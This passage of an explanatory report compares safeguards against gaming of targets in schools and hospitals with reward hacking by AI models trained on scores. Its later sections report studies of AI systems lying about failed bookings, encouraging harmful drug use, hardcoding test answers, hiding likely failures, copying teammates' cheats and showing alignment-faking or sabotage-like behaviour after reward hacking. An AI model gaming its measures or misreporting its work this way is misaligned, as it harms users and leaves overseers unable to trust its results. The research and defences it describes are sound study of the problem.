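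If the rating is the average of the two scores, managers earn the most points, 5.5, by spending all ten hours on waiting times. If a coin toss at the end of the year decides which score counts, the same choice earns either 11 points or nothing, while dividing their time almost equally guarantees about 5.2. Managers who dislike risk would probably accept the slightly lower average for that certainty, and patients would get both kinds of improvement.

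Ederer, Holden and Meyer show in a theoretical model that deliberate vagueness, with a lottery deciding which pay formula applies, can beat any clear formula in some settings, particularly when the employer badly needs two different tasks done. The vagueness also exposes workers to more risk, so they may want higher pay. The model assumes that workers understand the lottery and trust the employer to run it fairly.

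The evidence from public services is indirect. English hospitals could prepare for the weeks when the government measured emergency waits only because they knew the dates. In Indonesia, varied exam questions helped reduce cheating, but the study did not measure whether teachers coached less. Vagueness also gives staff less guidance about what to improve, which may be a serious loss where they need guidance most.

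### Pay by rank among similar pupils

A pass mark makes some pupils more valuable to a school than others. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed a bonus to which every pupil contributes. An education authority groups pupils who start the year at the same level. At the end of the year it tests them and works out what share of the group each pupil outscored. It then adds up the shares for each teacher's pupils and pays the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total.

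Suppose five teachers each have one pupil who started the year weak and one who started strong. Each pupil competes with the four others who started at the same level.

| Teacher | Weak starter's final score | Share beaten | Strong starter's final score | Share beaten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.25 | 82 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B | 42 | 1.00 | 75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| C | 35 | 0.50 | 88 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
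| D | 28 | 0.00 | 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E | 38 | 0.75 | 79 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

At £400 per point, teacher C earns £600 and teacher D earns nothing. With a pass mark of 40, C and D would have tied with one pass each. The rank system also gives D a reason to help the weakest pupil of all. If D raised that pupil's score from 28 to 31, the pupil would overtake A's pupil and D would earn £100, even though 31 is still far below the pass mark.

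Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, a bonus of this kind leads teachers to give every pupil the amount of help that is best for society. In the simplest version of their model, an hour of help adds the same amount to every pupil's knowledge, which may not be true in real classrooms.

The scheme could also reduce coaching. It uses only the order of the scores, so a harder test does not matter if it is harder for everyone. The authority can therefore set a new test every year, without the repeated questions that make coaching easy. Officials also cannot improve the results by lowering a pass mark.

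However, ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more, because half of the contests are always lost. Barlevy and Neal recommend tracking progress with a separate test that has no stakes. They acknowledge that their scheme does not address outright cheating, and that teachers could still neglect qualities such as curiosity that the scheme's test does not cover.

### Trials in China, Uganda and Tanzania

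In *Pay by Design* (2016), Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues compared three ways of ranking mathematics teachers in 216 rural primary schools in western China. One used the class's average score at the end of the year, another used its average gain, and the third used Barlevy and Neal's method. Only the third clearly raised scores, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and pupils at all starting levels benefited. Teachers ranked this way covered more of the curriculum, including more advanced material, and their pupils did better on difficult questions.

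Doubling the bonuses from about one month's salary to two had no significant effect, so the way the scheme combined pupils' scores seems to have mattered more than the amount of money. The two simpler schemes had no pass mark, but teachers still concentrated on the pupils they thought would gain most from their help, so removing a cut-off is evidently not enough to make teachers treat all pupils alike.

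In Uganda, teachers encouraged weak pupils to leave before the final primary school exam because poor results brought the teachers unwelcome attention. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pay by rank would give teachers a reason to keep these pupils. The study covered 302 schools and 9,000 pupils, according to J-PAL's *Leveraging Teacher Incentives to Improve Student Performance and Reduce Dropout in Uganda*.

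Gilligan and colleagues report that under pay by rank, attendance two school years later rose from 56 to 60 per cent. The gain was concentrated in schools with textbooks, where attendance rose from 57 to 64 per cent. Pupils there who could already use the books also learned more mathematics. Schools without books showed little improvement, although their teachers reported the same increase in effort. Pay by rank may therefore discourage schools from pushing out weak pupils, but it can't replace basic equipment.

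The trial in Tanzania gave the least favourable results for pay by rank. Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, assigned 60 public primary schools to pay by rank, 60 to a simpler scheme and 60 to no bonus. The simpler scheme paid teachers for each skill a pupil mastered, from recognising numbers to multiplication, and paid more for skills that fewer pupils mastered. Both schemes had the same budget, and the average bonus was about 3.5 per cent of a year's salary.

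| Effect after two years, in standard deviations | Test that determined bonuses | Test with no stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Several skill thresholds | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| Pay by rank | 0.13 | 0.041 (not significant) |

The simpler scheme did at least as well, and it cost less to run because pupils needed only one test a year. It still had cut-offs, but so many that almost every pupil was near one. Gains were similar for pupils at all starting levels under both schemes. Teachers under pay by rank expected bonuses 18 per cent lower than the other group did, which may have weakened their motivation.

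Less than half of each gain appeared on the no-stakes test. Because the two tests had similar content, Mbiti and colleagues think pupils tried harder on the one that counted. Pay by rank did not eliminate the difference in gains between the tests. None of the three trials compared familiar tests with completely new ones, so Barlevy and Neal's remedy for coaching remains untested.

The simple schemes in China ranked teachers by class averages, while the one in Tanzania specified which skills to teach and paid teachers for each success. Because of this difference, the two countries' results contradict each other less than they seem to. Lazear's argument may explain why clear targets like Tanzania's could work well where many children have not yet learned the basics.

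### Paired indicators

An authority can also pair a target with a second indicator that would get worse if staff gamed the first. England paired its eight-minute ambulance target with a second time limit, and Medicare could pair the readmission rate with its count of days in acute care. A target for new eye patients could have been paired with a limit on delays to follow-up appointments.

Paired measures work best against gaming that shifts effort or moves cases outside the measure. They are less useful against falsified records if the same staff supply both numbers. They also require someone to foresee where the harm will appear.

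Attaching stakes to the second indicator gives staff a stronger reason to protect the neglected work but also a reason to game the indicator, while leaving it without stakes keeps it a better check but may not change what anyone does. Studies using paired indicators have exposed gaming in several of the services described above, but they did not test whether adding a second indicator prevented it.

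### Composite ratings and England's hospital league tables

A composite rating combines many indicators into one score, which makes it harder to succeed by concentrating on one of them. But good results in one area can hide bad results in another. Suppose a hospital's rating averages 20 measures, each scored from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). If one service's score worsens from 1 to 4, the average worsens by only 3 / 20 = 0.15, and managers can offset this by improving three easier measures by one point each.

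Bevan and Hood point out that under England's old star ratings, a hospital with the top rating could contain a scandalously poor service. They cite a 2004 study that found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult intensive care.

In September 2025 the government began ranking all NHS trusts in England every quarter and promised the best performers more freedom, including over how they spend surpluses. According to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, the overall ranking averages each trust's scores on all the framework's measures and compares trusts of the same type. Separate tables, mainly for patients, rank trusts on individual measures.

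The King's Fund, a health think tank, objected that a trust's rank on four-hour emergency waits has no consistent relationship with its rank on 18-week waits or fast cancer diagnosis. Each trust also gets a single number for all its hospitals, and Manchester's largest trust runs ten, so a patient at a highly ranked trust may still face a long wait at the local hospital. The King's Fund suggested that the public might find a dashboard of the underlying data more useful. Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) adds that the rankings leave out many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival.

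The tables were still being criticised a year later, when the Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) examined flaws in their design. According to a summary by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, an NHS library, the analysis identified five problems in the latest results for acute hospitals and called for a simpler, more consistent method.

A table with fewer measures would be easier to understand and would show more clearly why a hospital had moved up or down. But each measure would count for more, so hospitals would have more to gain by gaming it. Adding measures reduces that incentive but makes a serious failure in one department easier to miss. Publishing the individual results beside the overall rank helps keep such failures from being overlooked, provided regulators act on the results.

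Abolishing league tables also has drawbacks. The Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services* says that pupils in Wales fell behind those in England after the Welsh government stopped publishing school tables.

### Choosing and revising the indicator

These safeguards matter less if the indicator is close to the result people want. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Gwyn Bevan's research, reports that tough sanctions can work when a target accurately measures something important and is hard to manipulate, but may do harm when the target is only a rough proxy, as in policing. It gives waiting times and ambulance response times as examples of good targets. Yet staff falsified both, so even a good indicator needs checking.

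The Institute for Government recommends that ministers develop targets with the people who must meet them, and change or abolish targets that have harmful side effects. This is sensible advice, but involving staff lets them bargain for easy targets, and frequent changes make progress harder to follow.

The table compares the main design features.

| Feature | Gaming it addresses | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
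|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Falsified records | Strong, from a randomised trial in Gujarat and sudden changes after automation in China, but monitors can be bought | Equipment or outside staff, and supervision of both |
| Random audits | Falsified records and improper exclusions | Moderate, because the Gujarat trial tested them only with other changes | Repeat checks, and penalties that employers may be unwilling to impose |
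| Unpredictable measures | Coaching and neglect of work that a known measure omits | Weak, mostly theory | More risk and less guidance for staff |
| Pay by rank among similar pupils | Attention to cases near a cut-off, and pushing out weak pupils | Mixed, from randomised trials in three countries | Tests at the start and end of the year, and records that link them |
| Several thresholds instead of one | Attention to cases near a cut-off | Promising, from one randomised trial | Detailed testing of separate skills |
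| Paired indicators | Shifted effort and cases moved outside the measure | Good for detecting gaming, little evidence on preventing it | More data to collect, and a second number to protect |
| Composite ratings | Concentration on a single indicator | Weak, and they can hide serious failures | Results that are hard to interpret |

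## How AI models trained on outcomes game their measures

Developers of AI assistants can't write down everything that makes an answer good, so they train the model on a score that stands in for it.

### How reward training works

Reward training, which researchers call reinforcement learning, repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts a task, usually several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
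2. A measure scores each attempt. It could be a set of software tests, a person's rating or a figure that somebody records months later.
3. A program adjusts the model's internal settings so that whatever raised the score becomes more likely.

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's attempts use a shortcut that scores better than honest work, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1.5. After ten rounds the model will use it about 75 per cent of the time, without anyone having to plan it. A head teacher who exempts weak pupils from a test has probably worked out what the school will gain, but training can produce a similar trick by trial and error, as long as the model occasionally tries it.

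Suppose a developer trains an AI assistant to advise people in debt, rewarding it whenever a user owes less six months later. Sound budgeting advice would earn a reward, but so would advice to sell a car the user needs for work, or to borrow from relatives if the developer counts only bank loans. If users in trouble tend to stop reporting their debts, advice that discourages them from reporting would also improve the average result.

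Such a reward is also slow and noisy. Suppose one style of advice lowers debt by £50 more than another, and people's debts vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of £2,000. The developer would need about 25,000 users for each style to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI and well-being, argues that because such outcomes are delayed and hard to observe, training uses quicker substitutes such as engagement.

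### Training on ratings

Developers usually substitute a rating for the outcome they want. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a model is trained too heavily to raise this score. They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold-standard" model and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they trained a model to score well on these imitations, its gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

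*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the early rise as proportional to √K, where K measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. For example, a curve of √K − K/10 peaks at K = 25 and returns to zero at K = 100. Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The effect of paying teachers a bonus for test scores can follow the same pattern.

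Chatbots can be trained on approval from users instead of paid raters, but some users are more likely to approve of harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed and the user couldn't see the error. In another, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only 2 per cent of them would approve if the chatbot encouraged them to continue. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users, while giving the others appropriate advice.

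This harm would barely change an average across all users, just as the English eye patients who lost their sight could go unnoticed in national figures. General tests for flattery and toxic language also did not distinguish this chatbot from the original. However, the researchers built the susceptible users into the simulation, so the experiment does not show how common such people are or how strongly they would respond.

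In a later experiment at Meta with real users, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot partly on predicted "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add to a message (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The most heavily trained version received 28 per cent more hearts than a version without this training, but its helpfulness score was 16 per cent lower.

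Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and the chatbot began ending conversations unnecessarily. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. These changes were much milder than the behaviour in the simulations, though Meta was also rewarding the chatbot for helpfulness and safety.

### Judgements in hindsight

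A developer can instead ask for the rating after the user has seen the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers choosing among three products. Only the chatbot had access to the products' features. A language model played both the shopper and the rater.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase separately from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature the shopper needed scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when the cheapest suitable product was £400 scored 0.8.

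When the rater gave a rating straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted, although neither did. When the rater learned whether the purchase had met the shopper's needs before giving a rating, satisfaction and the purchase score both rose. The chatbot trained on these later ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

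This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters. But the chatbots were trained on simulated outcomes. A shopper can also find out fairly quickly that a television has the wrong screen, while someone who follows bad debt advice may not know for years.

### Tutors rewarded for what pupils learn

AI tutors can be trained on something closer to an outcome, because a test can follow each lesson. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor that taught another language model and was rewarded when this pupil could solve the problem after their conversation. The tutor's designers expected that rewarding it only for the pupil's correct solutions would lead it to give many answers away, so they also rewarded good teaching.

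Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used a harder test. They removed everything the tutor had said, leaving only the simulated pupil's own notes, and then had the pupil solve a new version of the problem. This is similar to setting fresh exam questions to make coaching less useful.

Rewarding an AI tutor for its pupil's measured gain did not stop it from giving answers away. The researchers had added two rules, one against false statements and one against handing over the solution. The tutor handed over the solution in 61 per cent of conversations without these rules and in 31 per cent with them. The pupil's measured gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. Giving the answer neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training did not discourage it. These figures come from one small model trained once under each set of rules.

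The full version of the tutor also stopped setting independent work. The benefits of such work appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect.

Simulated pupils can still be useful. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor trained against a simulated student. In a study with people, that tutor did better than both a tutor without reward training and one trained against a general-purpose model playing the student.

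### Coding models that satisfy the tests

Developers have used reward training heavily for coding models because software is easier to check than teaching. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that a coding model typically receives a program and a description of a fault, and earns its reward by passing hidden tests. The study found reward hacking in leading models, which differed in how often they did it and how far they went.

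Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem with a kind of audit test. They gave coding agents, models that write and run code on their own, 30 projects ranging from a small data reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature in isolation, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together as the instructions required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, while a hidden test required both in one request.

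Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. For projects under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. For those over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up memorised answers. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

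Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. A lookup table of test answers is plainly gaming, but an agent could build features that fail together because the project was too hard for it. Education researchers have the same difficulty separating gaming from other causes when results on a state test and a national test differ. The agents were revising their code to pass the tests, not undergoing further training, so the study shows gaming within a task but not how a model learns to do it.

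Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has seen such habits develop during training on real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an assistant that the company updates as often as every five hours, based on how users respond to its work. In one comparison, the assistant's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 per cent.

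Cursor's assistant also learned to game its training in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so the assistant began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. This kept those failures out of its results, much as schools exempted weak pupils from a test. The assistant also put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written, much as a surgeon can protect their death rate by turning away high-risk patients. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

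Figures for a separate code-completion model show why the number of attempts matters. Cursor reports that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if users worked as much as before, they accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total. They also had fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss, which they may well have preferred, but the acceptance rate alone would exaggerate the improvement.

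### From reward hacking to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may start to misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking in the coding tasks it uses for training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the study linked this hacking to later behaviour such as pretending to share the trainers' aims, cooperating with malicious goals and acting in ways that resembled sabotage.

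In a separate test, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) rose when a model began to reward hack. Models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. When the training instructions presented the hacks as acceptable, misaligned behaviour stayed close to the level of models that had never hacked. The rise therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model learns the hacks as a breach of the rules.

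### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and asked agents to report if they could not complete the task as specified.

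When AI agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Other experiments tested why:

- **Approval.** Telling lone agents that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record did so.
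- **Example.** An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Approval was therefore not the only cause, and some agents may have copied the cheat simply because it showed them code that passed.
- **Habit.** On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

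Most of these results come from one OpenAI model. The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

Bevan and Hood feared that honest hospitals would likewise learn that honesty went unrewarded. In Vaid's closest test of this, agents saw a record of six honest teammates whose correct code had failed, with no example of cheating to copy. Of these agents, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Seeing honest work fail therefore encouraged cheating, but far less than seeing a cheat accepted.

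The comparison is limited because Vaid's agents had no jobs or income to lose, and their training did not continue during the experiments, so they were responding to the record in front of them. A hospital manager might resist gaming for years before giving in, and usually knows how to alter a waiting list without seeing another hospital do it. Vaid's results make it more plausible that gaming would spread in teams of AI agents, but they are little help in estimating how many hospitals would follow a neighbour's example.

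Competition played a larger part in a simulation by Google DeepMind. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one found a flaw in the automatic marking. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through their shared library, and the agents used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. According to DeepMind, some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. This behaviour is closer to the gaming Bevan and Hood described, though the evidence is a single run with no comparison group.

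### Evidence from real users' lives

There is strong evidence that AI models game their measures when trained on coding tasks or with simulated users. There is much less evidence about training on the outcomes that would matter most to a real user, such as lower debt or better health a year later. The systems below come closest to being trained on such outcomes.

| System | What training rewarded | Source of the results | Separate check |
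|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping adviser (Liang and colleagues) | Ratings after the purchase | Simulated shoppers | Better purchases, including in a human study |
| Mathematics tutor (Macina and colleagues) | Success on a new problem | A simulated pupil | Better teaching in automated evaluations |
| Coding assistant (Jackson and colleagues) | Users' responses, usually within an hour | Real programmers | More edits kept |
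| Advertisement writer | Predicted clicks | Past Facebook advertisements | More clicks in a randomised trial |
| Selector of practice problems | Estimated mastery of the subject | Real pupils | Better results in an unaided exam |

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of training a model on a commercial result. Jiang and colleagues used past click rates to train a model that rewrites advertisements, then tried it with about 35,000 advertisers for ten weeks. People clicked on these advertisers' advertisements 6.7 per cent more often than on those of advertisers with an earlier model. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to count purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. The trial measured success for the advertiser, so it does not show whether the people who clicked were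 glad they had.

The best evidence of a lasting benefit to users comes from schools in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave pupils on a five-month programming course the same chatbot, but randomly assigned half of them to do practice problems in a fixed order. For the rest, an algorithm estimated what each pupil had mastered, partly from their conversations with the chatbot, and chose the difficulty of the next problem. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a written exam without AI help.

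The algorithm was not rewarded for exam results, so it could not learn tricks to raise them. This makes the gain more convincing, but the trial did not test what happens when exam results are the reward. The algorithm could also choose only among four levels of difficulty, which left it far less room for gaming than a chatbot that can say anything.

Health applications have similar limits. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes programs trained with rewards to choose among fixed ways of encouraging people to exercise, stop smoking or look after their teeth, with promising early results. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used records of a health coaching chatbot to estimate how different rules for using its tools would perform. Always using the tools looked best overall, but for one of four types of user it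 looked worse than never using them, on both the objective measure and satisfaction. A developer who rewarded only the overall result could miss that difference.

None of these projects trained a conversational assistant on what happened to real users months later. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests a step in that direction, training on what people do after a conversation, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, but it has not yet shown that this works over long periods.

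## Which protections could carry over to AI assistants

Suppose the debt-advice assistant discussed earlier asks each user to link a bank account and type in any other debts, and earns its reward if the user's total debt has fallen by at least 10 per cent six months later. The main forms of gaming in schools and hospitals all have a likely counterpart here.

A user who owes £5,000 could borrow £600 from a sister to pay down a credit card. If the user doesn't think of a family loan as debt, the recorded total falls to £4,400 and the assistant earns its reward, though the user still owes £5,000. Leaving rent unpaid would have the same effect if the form doesn't ask about it. Advice to leave the heating off or cancel a dental appointment would reduce the debt but harm the user. The assistant could also coach users to report lower debts, perhaps by reminding them to update their figures just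 after a repayment.

The 10 per cent line makes some users worth more than others, as a pass mark does with pupils. Training can add to this. In one common method, the model learns from the difference between its successes and failures on the same case. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the strength of the lesson from k successes in G attempts is

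√(k × (G − k)) / G

If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the standard deviation across eight attempts is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none. An assistant practising on simulated users would therefore learn most from users who succeed about half the time, and nothing from those who fail whatever it suggests.

Users with hopeless debts might also leave. Suppose the developer instead rewards the average fall in debt. Of 100 users, 70 reduce their debts by £600 each and the other 30 each end up owing £400 more, so the average fall is £300. If discouraging replies drive away 20 of those 30, the average fall among the remaining 80 users is £475.

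### Outcome data the assistant cannot change

With users' permission, the developer could get balances from lenders instead of asking the users. This would deal with users being coached on what to report, much as central marking dealt with teachers who added points.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examined this kind of protection fairly directly by giving coding agents tests that contradicted their written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents could read and edit the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that decline in performance, but they could still write code that recognised a test and gave the expected answer. The experiment used 2025 models and did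 not train them further.

Liang and colleagues achieved similar protection by using later ratings for their shopping chatbot, because its sales talk could not change the simulated outcome. They argue that the method helps even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot influence the errors to its advantage.

Lenders' data would still miss the sister's loan, and more analysis of the same data may not help. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this for training with a fixed automatic check in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose the assistant's answers and the lenders' figures would be the same whether every successful user repaid their debts or half borrowed from relatives. The training record would then be the same too, and no program that sees only this record could tell which had happened, so somebody has to add information from outside it.

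### A second outcome kept out of training

An audit test is one source of outside information. An independent body could telephone a random sample of users and ask about all their debts, their rent and whether they had skipped meals. The developer would never use the answers as a reward.

Checking an AI assistant against a measure it was not trained on can expose gaming, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a counselling assistant to satisfy a reward model built from psychologists' preferences and tested it on a separate counselling benchmark. The reward score rose throughout training, while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

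*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example that involved no retraining. After a change to a system's instructions, the share of its explanations that an AI judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, largely because the system copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. A second measure showed that the system had become no more precise at identifying defects.

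The protection weakens if developers keep choosing whichever version does best on the second measure. Stopping the counselling assistant at its peak would have been sensible, but a developer who chooses versions this way hundreds of times is in effect training on the benchmark. The debt assistant's developer would need to keep a telephone survey out of routine decisions about which version to release, or use a third measure to check it.

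### Random reviews of individual cases

A reviewer who looks through all of a user's finances could find the sister's loan. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such reviews work in training. They used small models that already cheated in about a quarter of their attempts. In one task, a model was supposed to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it had learned to change the target instead. An automatic check gave 1.2 points for an apparent success and 0.2 for an honest failure. Auditors examined 28 per cent of the apparent successes.

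| Cases audited | Score for a caught cheat | Cheating at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of attempts | −0.8 | 50% |
| Random attempts, with the penalty scaled up for the audit rate | −5.94 | Under 1% |
| Tasks where the fewest attempts had passed | −0.8 | Under 1% |

The inequality for auditing staff explains the first two results. When a caught cheat scored −0.8, cheating averaged 0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−0.8) = 0.64, more than the 0.2 for an honest failure. The score for a caught cheat had to be below about −2.4 for cheating to average less than an honest failure.

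A developer can give a model any score, including a penalty of 99 times the gain, which no employee could bear. This advantage is limited because rare, enormous penalties make training erratic. Models trained with the scaled-up penalty solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted audits. A common training method also rescales the scores within each group of attempts, which shrinks a very large penalty. When Li and colleagues used this method with the scaled-up penalty, cheating stayed at 19 per cent in the one run they tried.

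Targeted audits worked best because cheating is reinforced most when few other attempts at the same task succeed. For the debt assistant, this would mean reviewing users whose debts fell when similar users' debts did not. Chicago chose classrooms to retest in much the same way.

In a second task, withholding the reward was not enough to stop cheating. Auditors checked every apparent success and scored cheats as ordinary failures, but cheating remained at between 1 and 21 per cent in three runs. Even targeted audits failed in that task when they covered 10 per cent of apparent successes, though 20 per cent was enough. If half of 100,000 debt users met the target, auditing 20 per cent of them would require 10,000 financial reviews.

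Moya and colleagues found that random audits worked well in a simpler task, where the automatic check covered only the last two digits of an answer. Ordinary training produced a model that passed the check 99.4 per cent of the time but was right 2.2 per cent of the time. When training included audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, and a correction designed to discourage cheating without discouraging correct answers, the model was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Both studies used small models and reviewers who never made mistakes, which is optimistic for household finances.

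Reviews can also reveal gaming that nobody anticipated. Baldo and colleagues had a second language model read 32 of the counselling assistant's replies every five training steps and write penalties for habits that the reward seemed to encourage. The final benchmark score was 3.80 with these penalties, compared with 3.37 without them. A similar reviewer could detect that a debt assistant was repeatedly suggesting family loans, though it would have no record of what users did afterwards.

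### Smooth rewards and users who leave

Rewarding every pound of debt repaid would remove the 10 per cent line. However, a reward that rises without limit could favour drastic advice. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a reward that levels off:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and r₀ is its score for a reference answer to the same question. After adjusting for answer length, an AI judge preferred the model trained on the levelled-off reward to the version from before reward training 71 per cent of the time. It almost never preferred the model trained on raw scores to that earlier version. Training on a reward curve that started flat and then rose abruptly led to reward hacking. Levelling off the reward helped less with the training method that compares several attempts at the same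 question.

If one unit of r stands for £500 of debt and r₀ is zero, the first £500 that a user repays adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from £1,500 to £2,000 repaid adds only 0.03. The curve is also flat at the bottom, so limiting a user's new debt to £1,500 instead of £2,000 would add only 0.03, and the assistant would again gain little from helping the people in most trouble. The developer could fix this by setting r₀ to a forecast for each user. If the forecast was a £2,000 rise in debt, limiting the rise to £1,500 would add 0.23. The experiment supports a reward that levels off, but the case for individual forecasts rests on an analogy with value-added targets for schools.

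The developer could protect users who might leave by counting everyone who started, as the charity in Kenya did with absent pupils. The effect depends heavily on the figure given to those who leave. In the earlier example, recording the 20 leavers' debts as unchanged would give an average fall of £380, so driving them away would still improve the developer's result. Recording a rise of £400 for each would bring the average fall back to £300. Lenders' data could supply the real figures, but users who leave can reasonably withdraw permission to share them.

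Nobody seems to have tested this rule in training an AI assistant. The nearest practical case is Cursor's coding assistant, which kept likely failures out of its results by issuing invalid commands. Theory about systems that recommend content is also relevant. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models how departures change the mix of people such a system serves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes how a system can alter its own data by changing its user base, and notes that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it. A debt assistant with no incentive to discourage people could therefore still do so by accident.

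### Paired measures of harm and choice

A developer could limit the harm an assistant causes while rewarding it for reducing debt. Safe RLHF, an existing method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trains the assistant to give the most helpful answers that keep average harm below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee the trained assistant will stay within the limit.

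An average can also conceal severe harm to a few users. Suppose one version of the assistant causes 100 users one unit of harm each, while another causes 98 users none and the other two 50 units each, perhaps because they lose their homes. Average harm is one unit in both cases. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average harm with a limit on its whole distribution, relative to that of a reference model. Under a strict version of this rule, the second assistant would fail because more of its users suffer severe harm. However, these methods measure harm in a model's answers, so they wouldn't detect that a user later went without heating.

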